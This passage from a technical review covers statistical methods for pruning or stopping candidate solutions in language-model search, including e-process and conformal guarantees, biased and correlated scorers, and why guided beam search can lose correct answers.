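Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions on general, medical and academic subjects. Two of the agents used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 rated their progress after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned in steps, which a process reward model scored. In the main experiments, they calibrated on 20% of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits.

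E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate within its limit on every dataset. The table shows the results for a limit of 0.40 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Power is the share of incorrect candidates that the program dropped.

| Rule for dropping a candidate | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Estimated ratio, variant of the 1/α threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
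| Raw score, threshold from calibrated maxima | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The third rule uses the same calibration as E-valuator but applies it to the raw score, so comparing the two shows the effect of the density ratio. The comparison is not quite fair, because the raw-score rule used much less of its permitted error. The scorer may have given so many candidates the same score that no threshold came closer to 0.40. But choosing at random between the two raw-score rules, in proportions that give a false-alarm rate of 0.31, would yield a power of only 0.55. The density ratio therefore seems to help, presumably because it uses the whole history of scores.

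The token savings were modest. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. The rules based on raw or recalibrated scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. However, skipping 16% of the problems at random would do almost as well as E-valuator, keeping 84% of the accuracy with 84% of the tokens. E-valuator's best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

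The scorers limited what any rule could achieve. The probability that a correct candidate outscored an incorrect one ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Sadhuka and colleagues also did not reuse the saved tokens. They suggest, for future work, that a best-of-N program could use them to start new candidates for the same prompt.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate over correct candidates like those in the calibration set, but the rate can vary widely between prompts. Suppose 90% of correct candidates come from easy prompts, where the program drops 2% of them, and 10% come from hard prompts, where it drops 80%. The overall false-alarm rate is 9.8%, within a 10% limit, but if a hard prompt has only one correct candidate, the program will usually drop it.

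This pattern is plausible because a low score may show only that the problem is hard, and dropping candidates for that reason does not help the program find the best one. On MATH, E-valuator dropped many candidates after their first step. Sadhuka and colleagues conclude that the first step matters a great deal for success, but the first score may also reflect the problem's difficulty.

A limit on the false-alarm rate also does not limit the risk of losing the best candidate in a group. If a prompt has ten correct candidates and the program drops one, the loss matters only if best-of-N would have returned that candidate. The top scorer may also be a wrong answer, which the guarantee does not cover. Under Joo and Klabjan's standard, a search fails when no viable prefix remains, and the chance of that depends on how correlated the candidates' scores are. If the scores are independent, the program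 will rarely lose all ten correct candidates, but if all ten make the same unusual move and the scorer rates it low, the program may drop them all. Unlike a fixed-share cut, a threshold can also leave no candidates, so the program needs a rule for that case.

*A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses e-process tests to decide when there is enough evidence to name the best of several options. But these tests rely on measuring each option repeatedly, which a program can't usefully do with a half-written candidate.

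The false-alarm guarantee holds when the model writes each candidate independently and the program only drops some of them, because every candidate still resembles those in the calibration set. It doesn't extend to searches that branch. In a beam search, for example, later candidates continue prefixes that the program kept because they scored well, so their scores are distributed differently from those in the calibration set.

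Hegazy and colleagues address this by calibrating on whole runs, in which a model makes a series of proposals and may adapt each one to the scorer's earlier responses. They warn that a scorer that is reliable on isolated proposals may still accept more and more bad ones as the model adapts to its responses. Their method requires past runs to be independent of one another and similar to the new run, but allows any dependence within a run.

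They also replace the estimated ratio with one whose average can't exceed 1. Their null hypothesis is that the current proposal is wrong, so a large ratio is now evidence that it is right. If L is the estimated ratio for the current proposal and L₁ to L_m are the ratios for m wrong proposals from the same round of past runs, the evidence is

(m + 1) × L / (L + L₁ + … + L_m)

If the current proposal is also wrong, its ratio is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 ratios. The expression therefore averages exactly 1 over these possibilities, however inaccurate the estimates are.

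The method limits the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong. If the program stops at the first one it accepts, this is the probability of accepting a wrong answer. That probability matters more to a user than the number of good candidates lost. The method needs a lot of data, however. With a 10% limit divided equally among 20 rounds, the first acceptance requires evidence of 200. The evidence can't exceed m + 1, where m is the number of wrong proposals collected from that round, so the program needs about 200 from each round. Hegazy and colleagues use further labelled runs to relax this requirement.

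All these guarantees weaken when the new task differs from the calibration data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a similar guarantee on models that control robots. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit in every certified run on familiar tasks, but in only 40% to 86% of runs on new ones.

The errors may also be concentrated in a few models. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applied a predictor of success and failure to coding agents absent from its training data. The errors differed little between most pairs of agents, but for Claude Opus 4.6, the predictor's confidence in failure was about 11 percentage points too high. A program that relied on that confidence would abandon more good runs than intended.

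### Stopping a chain of thought

Collecting labelled candidates for every model and task takes a lot of work, so *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses Ville's inequality without any calibration data. Its program monitors a single chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. After each paragraph, the program makes the model give a provisional answer. The main signal is how many times in a row this answer has stayed the same, up to eight.

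The program bets that the signal will exceed its own slow-moving average. If it stakes a fraction λ of its wealth and the signal exceeds the average by φ, its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λφ. When the wealth reaches 1/α, the program stops the model and returns the provisional answer. A second e-process bets that the signal will fall, and if it reaches its threshold first, the program gives up on the problem.

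The null hypothesis for the first e-process is that the signal has no tendency to rise above its average. Ville's inequality limits how often the program stops when this hypothesis is true. But the signal also rises when the model settles on a wrong answer. In that case the null hypothesis is false, and the limit does not apply.

Lee and colleagues state this limitation and measure its effect on 12 combinations of models and mathematics datasets. With α = 0.1, the program stopped early with a wrong answer in 36% of the runs that would have ended with a correct answer, and in 61% for the worst combination. With α = 0.01, it did so in 19%.

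They also prove a weaker limit on the false-alarm rate that holds even if the signal drifts upward. It equals α times the expected final wealth, which they estimate at 158 to 1,118 for the first e-process. Even with α = 0.01 and the lowest estimate, the limit is 158%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

The method still works well as a rule of thumb. With at most 60% of the usual tokens, it averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for the best version of a competing method that calibrated its thresholds on 50 examples. Letting the model finish gave 72.6%.

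*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives another guarantee that does not concern correctness. The method compares the probabilities a model assigns to its own text with those from a deliberately weakened version, and stops generation when the accumulated difference is large enough. Between 13.2% and 22.7% of the answers stopped this way were wrong. Adding a correctness check reduced this to 10.9%.

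### Certifying the most common answer

If a program returns the most common of many finished answers, an e-process can show when it has sampled enough of them. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test whether one particular answer, chosen in advance, is the model's most common answer to a prompt. To compare it with a rival, they compute

(1 + λ)^(times the chosen answer appeared) × (1 − λ)^(times the rival appeared)

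where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, each appearance of the chosen answer multiplies the result by 1.5, and each appearance of the rival halves it. If the rival is at least as common, the average multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. In practice, Ota and colleagues average over several values of λ.

The most common answer might also be one that has not appeared yet, so the program calculates a lower limit on the probability of the chosen answer and an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. After 100 samples, with a total permitted error of 5%, the upper limit is about 6.6%. The program certifies the chosen answer when that answer has beaten the leading rival and its lower limit exceeds this upper limit. The comparison with the rival and the two limits each get a third of the permitted error.

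On emergency-room cases, where Qwen3-30B's answers mostly agreed, CITE certified at least 98% of the chosen answers after an average of about 12 samples. To test its error rate, Ota and colleagues chose the second most common answer instead. CITE wrongly certified it in at most 5.2% of cases in any setting, which is within sampling error of the 5% limit.

Ota and colleagues stress that the certificate covers which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct. If a model's most common answer to 17 × 24 is 398 instead of 408, more samples will only strengthen the evidence that 398 is the most common. The certificate also requires independent samples from the model. Once a program has pruned candidates on their partial scores, the surviving answers no longer show how often the model gives each one, and the most common answer among them may be the one the scorer rates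 highest.

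## Scorers that are wrong in the same way every time

In a well-run trial, more data brings the estimate closer to the truth, because each new patient provides another unbiased measurement of the treatment's effect. Scoring the same text again does not work this way. Suppose a scorer's rating of a candidate is the candidate's true quality plus a fixed error, b, plus random scatter with variance σ². The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

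b² + σ²/n

More ratings shrink the second term but don't change the first, which comes from the persistent scorer error. If b is 6 points and σ is 8, the typical error is 10 points after one rating, 6.3 after sixteen and 6.0 after a thousand.

An error shared by all candidates cancels in their ranking, so the harm comes from errors that differ between candidates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a language model judges two versions of a system. The new version answers 65% of questions well and the old one 63%. The judge passes 5% of the bad answers from either version and 90% of the old version's good answers, but only 87% of the new version's. It therefore passes 58.3% of the new version's answers and 58.55% of the old version's, so the better version looks slightly worse. Testing more questions would make this result more precise but would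 not correct it.

### Repeated scoring and panels of scorers

Averaging repeated scores doesn't help with many reward models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a reward model that directly outputs a number will usually give the same text the same score every time. Generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score, vary from run to run, so averaging helps them. In training runs described in *RRC* (2026), accuracy rose steadily with the number of votes from a generative reward model, though each extra vote added less.

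Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random part of the error. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 when it rated the same answer ten times, while the standard deviation between three different judges was 0.10 to 0.22. Most of the disagreement between judges is therefore systematic, and rerunning any one judge would not reveal it.

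A program could instead average several different scorers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show that this cancels the ways in which each scorer differs from the panel's average, but not the errors that the whole panel shares. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families share. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. If k scorers have an average error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

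k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent scorers. For nine models this is 2.2, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even retraining a scorer from a different random starting point helps little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

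Clinical trials can also be wrong in the same way every time if they measure the wrong outcome. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevents sudden death. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die of heart rhythm disorders. No amount of further data on heartbeats would have shown this, and the investigators found out because they also counted deaths.

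According to *Flexible trial design in practice*, the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE drops arms that show too little benefit in failure-free survival, then judges the remaining arms on overall survival. The investigators assume that any benefit in overall survival will appear first in failure-free survival and be at least as large there. A search program usually has no second measurement, because it uses the same scorer to prune candidates and choose the winner.

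### An experiment with 50 cities

In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated scoring corrects a wrong ranking. They used the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A computer can solve small versions exactly, so the best next city is known at every point of the tour. The researchers generated and solved 24 problems with 50 cities each. At selected points on each optimal tour, a language model, Ministral-3-14B, scored eight possible next cities 16 times each.

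They selected two sets of points before seeing any scores. At 87 conflict points, the best next city was not the nearest one, so a scorer that favors short hops would go wrong. The other 96 were control points spread along the tours. The last row of the table shows the expected results of a random ranking.

| Points | Scorings | Average rank of the best city | Dropped when the program keeps 4 of 8 | Dropped when it keeps 6 of 8 |
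|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 4.64 | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| Control | 16 | 4.58 | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| Conflict | 1 | 5.11 | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Conflict | 16 | 5.11 | 64.4% | 39.1% |
| Random ranking | – | 4.50 | 50% | 25% |

At the control points, the scorer did about as well as chance. This alone doesn't prove a persistent error, because averaging also can't help a scorer that has no information. The conflict points are stronger evidence, because the scorer did worse than chance there. Keeping four cities after averaging 16 scorings dropped the best one in 56 of 87 cases, compared with 50 after a single scoring. A persistent bias toward nearby cities could explain the increase, since averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes let the best city through, but a difference of six cases may also be luck.

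At the conflict points, the average gap between the leader's score and the best city's score shrank from 20.5 to 12.3 points, but the average rank did not change. Averaging pulls down scores that were high by luck, so the gap shrinks even when the ranking gets no better. A researcher who looked only at the gaps might conclude that the scorer had improved.

These mistakes accumulate over a tour. With 16 scorings, keeping four cities preserved the best choice at every conflict point in none of the 24 problems, and keeping six did so in one. Random pruning that kept six would have done so in about eight. At the control points, the figures were four and eight problems.

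This standard is strict, because a program that picks a different city may still find a tour that is nearly as short. The experiment also used one mid-sized model on a geometric task, so the error may be larger or smaller for scorers of mathematics or code.

### How far apart two candidates must be

Qian and colleagues also work out what a program can safely conclude if it knows a limit on the persistent error. They assume that the scorer's expected rating of any candidate is within L of the candidate's true value, and that the scatter is no more extreme than a normal distribution's. The argument has three steps:

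1. After n ratings, a candidate's average is very likely to be within some distance u of the scorer's expected rating. This distance shrinks as n grows.
2. The true value is therefore within u + L of the average, so the program draws a confidence interval that extends u + L on each side.
3. The program deletes a candidate only if the top of its interval is more than a tolerance, ε, below the bottom of another candidate's interval. The deleted candidate's true value must then be more than ε below the other's.

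For A candidates and a total error probability of δ,

u = √(2σ² ln(π²n²A / 3δ) / n)

This value of u holds for every n at once, so the program can check the intervals after each rating. With eight candidates, σ = 10 and δ = 5%, u falls from 12.2 points after 16 ratings to 1.6 after 1,600, while L stays the same.

The rule never deletes a candidate within ε of the best, unless the intervals fail, which happens with probability at most δ. But it may not delete bad candidates either. In the worst case, the scorer rates the best candidate L too low and a rival L too high, so a true gap of Δ looks like Δ − 2L. The intervals then require the observed gap to exceed another 2L + ε. Even with unlimited ratings, the program can be sure of deleting the rival only if

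Δ > 4L + ε

Suppose L is 5 points and ε is 2. Two candidates with true values of 80 and 62 might receive average ratings of 75 and 67. Once repeated scoring has averaged out the random scatter, their intervals are 70 to 80 and 62 to 72. These overlap, so the program keeps both, however many more times it scores them. If the second candidate's true value were 50 instead, its average rating would be at most 55 and its interval would end at 60 or lower, so the program would delete it.

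The 4L condition is a limit of this certificate and does not apply to every method. Even the interval rule can delete a candidate with a gap smaller than 4L if the scorer's errors happen to be small or to favour the better candidate. To test the limit, Qian and colleagues simulated a best candidate with a true lead of 1 over 19 rivals, always with the worst possible errors. The program never deleted the best candidate. After 5,000 ratings of each candidate, it had deleted all the rivals when L was 0.23, 56% of them at 0.24 and none at 0.25.

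A separate proof shows that when the gap between two candidates' true values is at most 2L, it can be impossible for any method to tell which is better. Suppose that L is still 5 and the true values are 80 and 70. The scorer might give both candidates an average rating of 75, and might do the same if the values were swapped. The ratings would look identical in the two cases, so no method could use them to identify the better candidate.

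When the gap Δ is larger than 2L, the ratings contain some information, but extracting it may take many ratings. The minimum number is proportional to 1/(Δ − 2L)². With σ = 10 and a 5% error probability, a gap of 12 takes at least about 133 ratings on average, and a gap of 20 takes at least about 5.

| True gap, if L = 5 and ε = 2 | General condition | Effect of more ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Δ ≤ ε | None needed, because either candidate is good enough |
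| 2 to 10 | ε < Δ ≤ 2L | In the worst case, no method can tell which candidate is better |
| 10 to 22 | 2L < Δ ≤ 4L + ε | The better candidate may be identifiable, but the interval rule may never delete the other |
| Above 22 | Δ > 4L + ε | The interval rule deletes the worse candidate after enough ratings |

The third row exists because the true gap is unknown. If the gap were known in advance to be more than 10 points, the program could keep whichever candidate had the higher average. Without that knowledge, a candidate with an observed lead of 8 points could truly be 18 points ahead or 2 points behind.

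All of this requires a value for L. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) study a related problem in which a researcher has old data that may be biased and can collect new, unbiased data. They prove that without a limit on the bias, even with unlimited old data, no method can both save measurements when the old data is sound and avoid extra ones when it is misleading. A search program is in a weaker position because it normally has no unbiased data while it is running.

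### Learning a safe margin from finished searches

The practical rule in *PAC-CF* does not estimate L. It uses conformal calibration, a technique that sets a threshold from the ranking of past errors. The researchers first need a set of calibration tasks and a verifier, which is a procedure that can tell whether a finished solution is correct. They then take these steps:

1. They run the search on each calibration task without the filter, recording the candidates and scores at every check.
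2. After each search ends, they use the verifier to label the candidates that lead to a correct solution.
3. At every check with at least one such candidate, they subtract the highest score among the labelled candidates from the leader's score. This deficit is zero if a labelled candidate is in the lead.
4. They record the largest deficit for each task.
5. They sort these n numbers and choose the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)Q rounded up and Q is the desired coverage, such as 95%.
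6. In new searches, the program drops only candidates that are further behind the leader than this threshold.

If a new task is drawn in the same way as the calibration tasks, its largest deficit is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 deficits. It therefore has at least a k/(n + 1) chance of not exceeding the kth smallest calibration deficit, and k/(n + 1) is at least Q. When it does not exceed that value, the best labelled candidate at every check is close enough to the leader to survive. This guarantee therefore covers the third meaning of false pruning, losing the last viable prefix. The false-alarm guarantee of Sadhuka and colleagues instead limits the share of correct candidates that the program drops.

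The rank formula also determines the smallest usable calibration set. With 18 tasks and 95% coverage, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 deficits. With 19 tasks, 20 × 0.95 is exactly 19, so the threshold is the largest deficit. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 tasks. Qian and colleagues used 60 tasks, which makes k = 58 for 95% coverage. Their threshold was therefore the third-largest deficit, and the permitted probability of a miss was 1 − 58/61 = 4.9%.

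They illustrate the rule with Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, three possible first steps are

- 4 + 8, which leaves 7, 8 and 12 and scores 82;
- 8 ÷ 4, which leaves 2, 7 and 8 and scores 80; and
- 8 ÷ 8, which leaves 1, 4 and 7 and scores 76.

Only the last candidate can reach 24, because 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. A program that keeps the top two drops it. The candidate's deficit is 82 − 76 = 6, so the conformal rule keeps it if the threshold is at least 6. The rule also keeps the two dead ends, because it protects the solution by pruning less and doesn't correct the ranking.

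A less reliable scorer produces larger deficits and so a wider margin. On a scale of 0 to 100, the thresholds for Game24 ranged from 20 to 50 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the scorer and from 45 to 85 with Ministral-3-14B. The threshold covers both persistent error and scatter, so the researcher doesn't have to separate them.

### Savings, utility and surviving solutions

Qian and colleagues tested the filter with five search methods on about 100 tasks from each of the benchmarks Game24, Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange blocks) and GTA (planning the use of software tools). They limited the searches to 100, 200, 300 or 500 model calls per task. Averaged over methods and benchmarks, the filter reduced model calls by 6.1% to 9.5% and tokens by 6.8% to 10.3%, depending on the limit.

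The next table shows the change in utility, which is the percentage of tasks solved or, for GTA, a score for plan accuracy. ToolTree is one of the five search methods.

| Limit on model calls | Change in utility, in points (95% interval) | Change without ToolTree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.09 (0.25 to 1.94) | +0.27 |
| 200 | +0.81 (0.04 to 1.59) | −0.09 |
| 300 | +0.37 (−0.42 to 1.15) | −0.64 |
| 500 | +0.19 (−0.63 to 1.03) | −0.86 |

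The filter seems to help most when the budget is small, and much of the benefit comes from ToolTree. With a limit of 100 calls, the filter raised ToolTree's utility by 4.38 points (1.43 to 7.41). ToolTree also used 24% fewer tokens on tasks it finished within the limit both with and without the filter. In ToolTree, the filter replaced a cut that kept a fixed number of candidates, so this is the most direct comparison between a calibrated margin and a fixed-size cut. The margin did better by 9.1 points on Blocksworld and 7.1 points on GTA, but worse by 3 points on Game24. Across all five methods, the filter lowered results on Game24 by 1.8 points (0.6 to 3.2) with a limit of 500 calls.

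To check the guarantee itself, Qian and colleagues applied the thresholds to recorded Game24 searches that had run without the filter.

| Search method | Tasks in which a viable candidate survived every check | Share of all candidates dropped | Share of viable candidates dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT-MCTS | 97 of 100 | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| ToolChain* | 93 of 97 | 12.9% | 12.3% |
| LATS | 95 of 95 | 8.2% | 1.5% |
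| LevinTS | 75 of 80 | 4.6% | 7.3% |

At least one viable candidate survived in 97% of tasks, close to the 95% target. The last two columns suggest that the scorer only partly explains this result. With LATS, the filter dropped viable candidates much less often than others. With ToolChain*, it dropped them almost as often as candidates in general, and with LevinTS it dropped them more often than candidates in general. As in Kirin's experiment, solutions may have survived mainly because many checks had several good candidates. Only a comparison with random pruning could show whether that is the reason.

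With the filter active and a limit of 100 calls, a viable candidate survived every check in 461 of 473 Game24 searches and 494 of 495 Blocksworld searches. The conformal guarantee does not cover these figures, because the filter changed which checks the searches reached.

The results depend heavily on the chosen coverage. Lowering it from 95% to 90% moves the threshold from the third-largest of the 60 deficits to the sixth-largest. With Ministral-3-14B as the scorer, this reduced the threshold for ToolChain* on Blocksworld from 90 points to 15. Averaged over the five search methods at 500 calls, the token saving on Blocksworld rose from 0.3% to 23.4%, but the utility loss grew from 0.4 points to 7.8. Because a few difficult tasks determine the threshold, another sample of 60 might have given a very different one.

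### When the filter changes the search

The guarantee applies to the paths that the search takes without the filter. Once the program drops a candidate, it can use the saved calls elsewhere and reach checks that never occurred during calibration. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested a similar change on a model that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a movement. They calibrated the model's error margins to cover 90% of outcomes. With the same model, the margins covered only 55% when the test data contained many more large movements than the calibration data.

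Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new mix restored coverage to 91%, but the 500 weighted examples carried only about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses similar reweighting for agents whose own actions change the data they see. Such reweighting might extend the pruning guarantee to filtered searches, but only for checks that the unfiltered search sometimes reaches, because otherwise there are no calibration examples to reweight.

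The guarantee also leaves out tasks in which the unfiltered search never reached a check with a viable candidate, and these are likely to be the hardest. For the other tasks, it covers only whether a solution remains reachable, and the search may still fail to find it. The labels may also be hard to obtain or incomplete. In Game24, a computer can determine exactly which numbers lead to 24, but few tasks allow this.

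A new scorer, search method or type of task requires a new calibration. For UCT-MCTS on Game24, the threshold was 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 85 with Ministral-3-14B. At least 6 of the 60 calibration tasks for Ministral had a deficit of 80 or more. With a threshold of 30, the program would have dropped every viable candidate at some check in each of those tasks.

The scorer's errors can also change after calibration, for example when developers update the model that writes the candidates. Schultzberg warns that a system acting on its scores stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal such a change, and recommends testing a random share of its decisions. A search program could do this by running a few randomly chosen tasks without the filter, which would also provide new calibration data.

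## Why more candidates and more steps can lose the right answer

A larger search gives the model more chances to write a correct solution, but it also gives the scorer more wrong ones to reject. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam searches of different sizes with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently and the program drops none. Beam search found correct solutions more often than repeated sampling when the search was small, but less often when it was large.

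### Beam search and repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They guided a search with a process reward model or a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end up correct. At each check, the program kept b partial solutions and the model generated eight continuations of each. The search ended with b complete solutions, which they compared with b generated independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is correct.

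With the process reward model on GSM8K, a guided search that returned one solution beat a single independent attempt by more than 20 percentage points. At 16 solutions, the search was behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. With the value model on MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Guided search's coverage still rose as the search grew, but more slowly than repeated sampling's.

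The shortfall was larger on harder problems. This table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with guided search minus its coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
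| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

These comparisons match the number of finished solutions but not the computation. Because the model writes eight continuations for every one that survives, a search that ends with 4 solutions generates about as much text as 32 independent attempts. At equal compute, guided search would look even worse. However, coverage counts a correct solution even if nobody can identify it. This measure suits computer-checked proofs and code that comes with tests, but a user who needs one answer to an ordinary question can't use all 32 attempts.

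Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model to keep 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. They had the generator complete each MATH candidate 16 times (4 times on GSM8K) and counted the candidate as viable if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator had written viable candidates, but the program dropped them all at some step. In the rest, the generator wrote none. The program dropped every viable candidate most often when fewer than a quarter of the candidates were viable.

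This viability test is easy to pass. A prefix that leads to the right answer only 5% of the time passes it 56% of the time, so some of the "viable" candidates had little chance of reaching the right answer, and a good scorer might also have dropped them.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates at the first step, up to 256, while keeping the number of survivors fixed. With more candidates, more problems had at least one viable candidate. But the share of problems in which the program kept a viable candidate barely rose, levelled off or fell.

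### Tree search with a stronger scorer

The process reward model in these experiments may have been unusually weak, since Yu and colleagues found that its training data was noisy and missing some labels. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) used a later one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and compared best-of-8 with several kinds of search on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

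| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 candidates | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight answers correct | 79.8% |

Monte Carlo tree search finishes a solution from each new branch and uses the final scores to decide where to branch next. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, and it finished fewer solutions than the other methods.

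Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8. Greedy search did slightly worse, with p-values of about 0.04, but Cinquin and colleagues made more than a dozen comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The evidence that guided search didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The searches also generated considerably more text than best-of-8.

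Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable early scores. The scores' correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable because the model has not yet written the remaining steps. Under the √t formula, a correlation of 0.5 at the end corresponds to about 0.37 when 55% of the information is available, roughly ten steps before the end of a 22-step solution. The scorer may therefore be about as accurate on early text as on late text, with the correlation lower only because less of the solution has been written.

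### A lower bound on the risk

Joo and Klabjan attribute the loss of viable prefixes to the behaviour of extreme scores. A greedy search always keeps a non-viable prefix if, for some cut-off score, every viable prefix scores below it and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it.

To calculate the probability of this event, they assume that each score is the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are V viable prefixes and U non-viable ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the noise, and let λ be the distance from the best viable prefix's noise-free score up to the cut-off. Then

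P(greedy search keeps a non-viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^U]

The first factor is a lower bound on the probability that all viable prefixes stay below the cut-off. The bracket is a lower bound on the probability that at least one non-viable prefix exceeds it. We can multiply the two bounds because the noise is independent. The inequality holds for every λ, so we choose the λ that maximizes the right-hand side.

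A beam that keeps w prefixes loses every viable one only if at least w non-viable prefixes outrank them all. The bracket therefore becomes the probability that at least w of the U non-viable prefixes exceed the cut-off:

P(beam keeps no viable prefix) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × P(Binomial(U, r) ≥ w)

where r = 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ). With w = 1, this is the greedy bound again.

Both formulas give a minimum risk, and the actual risk can be much higher. A lower minimum does not prove that the risk has fallen, so we need exact probabilities to see how extra candidates affect it.

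### Is width the problem?

The following figures are this report's own. Suppose every viable prefix has a true value of 1, every non-viable prefix has a true value of 0, and the scorer is unbiased, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a beam that keeps a quarter of the candidates.

| Viable | Non-viable | Greedy search: lower bound | Greedy search: actual risk | Beam: risk of losing every viable prefix |
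|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.20 | 0.44 | below 0.001 |

Adding 48 non-viable prefixes raises the greedy risk from 56% to 79%. But generating four times as many candidates from the same model should also produce about four times as many viable ones, as in the last row. The greedy risk then falls to 44%, and the beam's risk almost disappears. Under independent normal noise, the harm comes from viable prefixes being a small share of the candidates, and a wider search does not change that share.

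When the noise is normal, a prefix with a higher score is more likely to be viable, because extreme noise is so rare. In this example, a viable prefix is 4.5 times as likely as a non-viable one to score close to 2, and 12 times as likely to score close to 3. A larger pool has a higher winning score, so its winner is more likely to be viable.

Joo and Klabjan warn that a wider search is more likely to find a good prefix, but also more likely to include a bad one that scores high. In their own experiments, however, ordinary beam search was more accurate with 64 candidates than with 16 for both language models they tested, on all four sets of mathematics problems.

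*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* goes further and derives a maximum useful number of candidates. The best of n − 1 wrong candidates is expected to score about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above their true value. If the correct candidate's lead is Δ, this bonus exceeds the lead once n is larger than

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

When the lead equals the noise, the limit is 2.6 candidates. The derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, so the correct share shrinks as the pool grows. Even under this assumption, choosing by score from a pool larger than the limit is better than choosing at random. With 16 candidates and Δ = σ, the correct one has the highest score 26% of the time, while a random draw picks it 6% of the time.

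*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* tested the theory with beams that kept one to four candidates. With a process reward model as the scorer, widening the beam from one to four raised the accuracy of three language models by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, which measures how predictable text is to the model that generated it, one model's accuracy stayed flat and the others' fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Random scores would have left accuracy unchanged on average, so a real fall means that perplexity favoured wrong steps. The larger fall may be partly due to chance, because that model's accuracy at a beam width of four had a standard error of 3.4 points.

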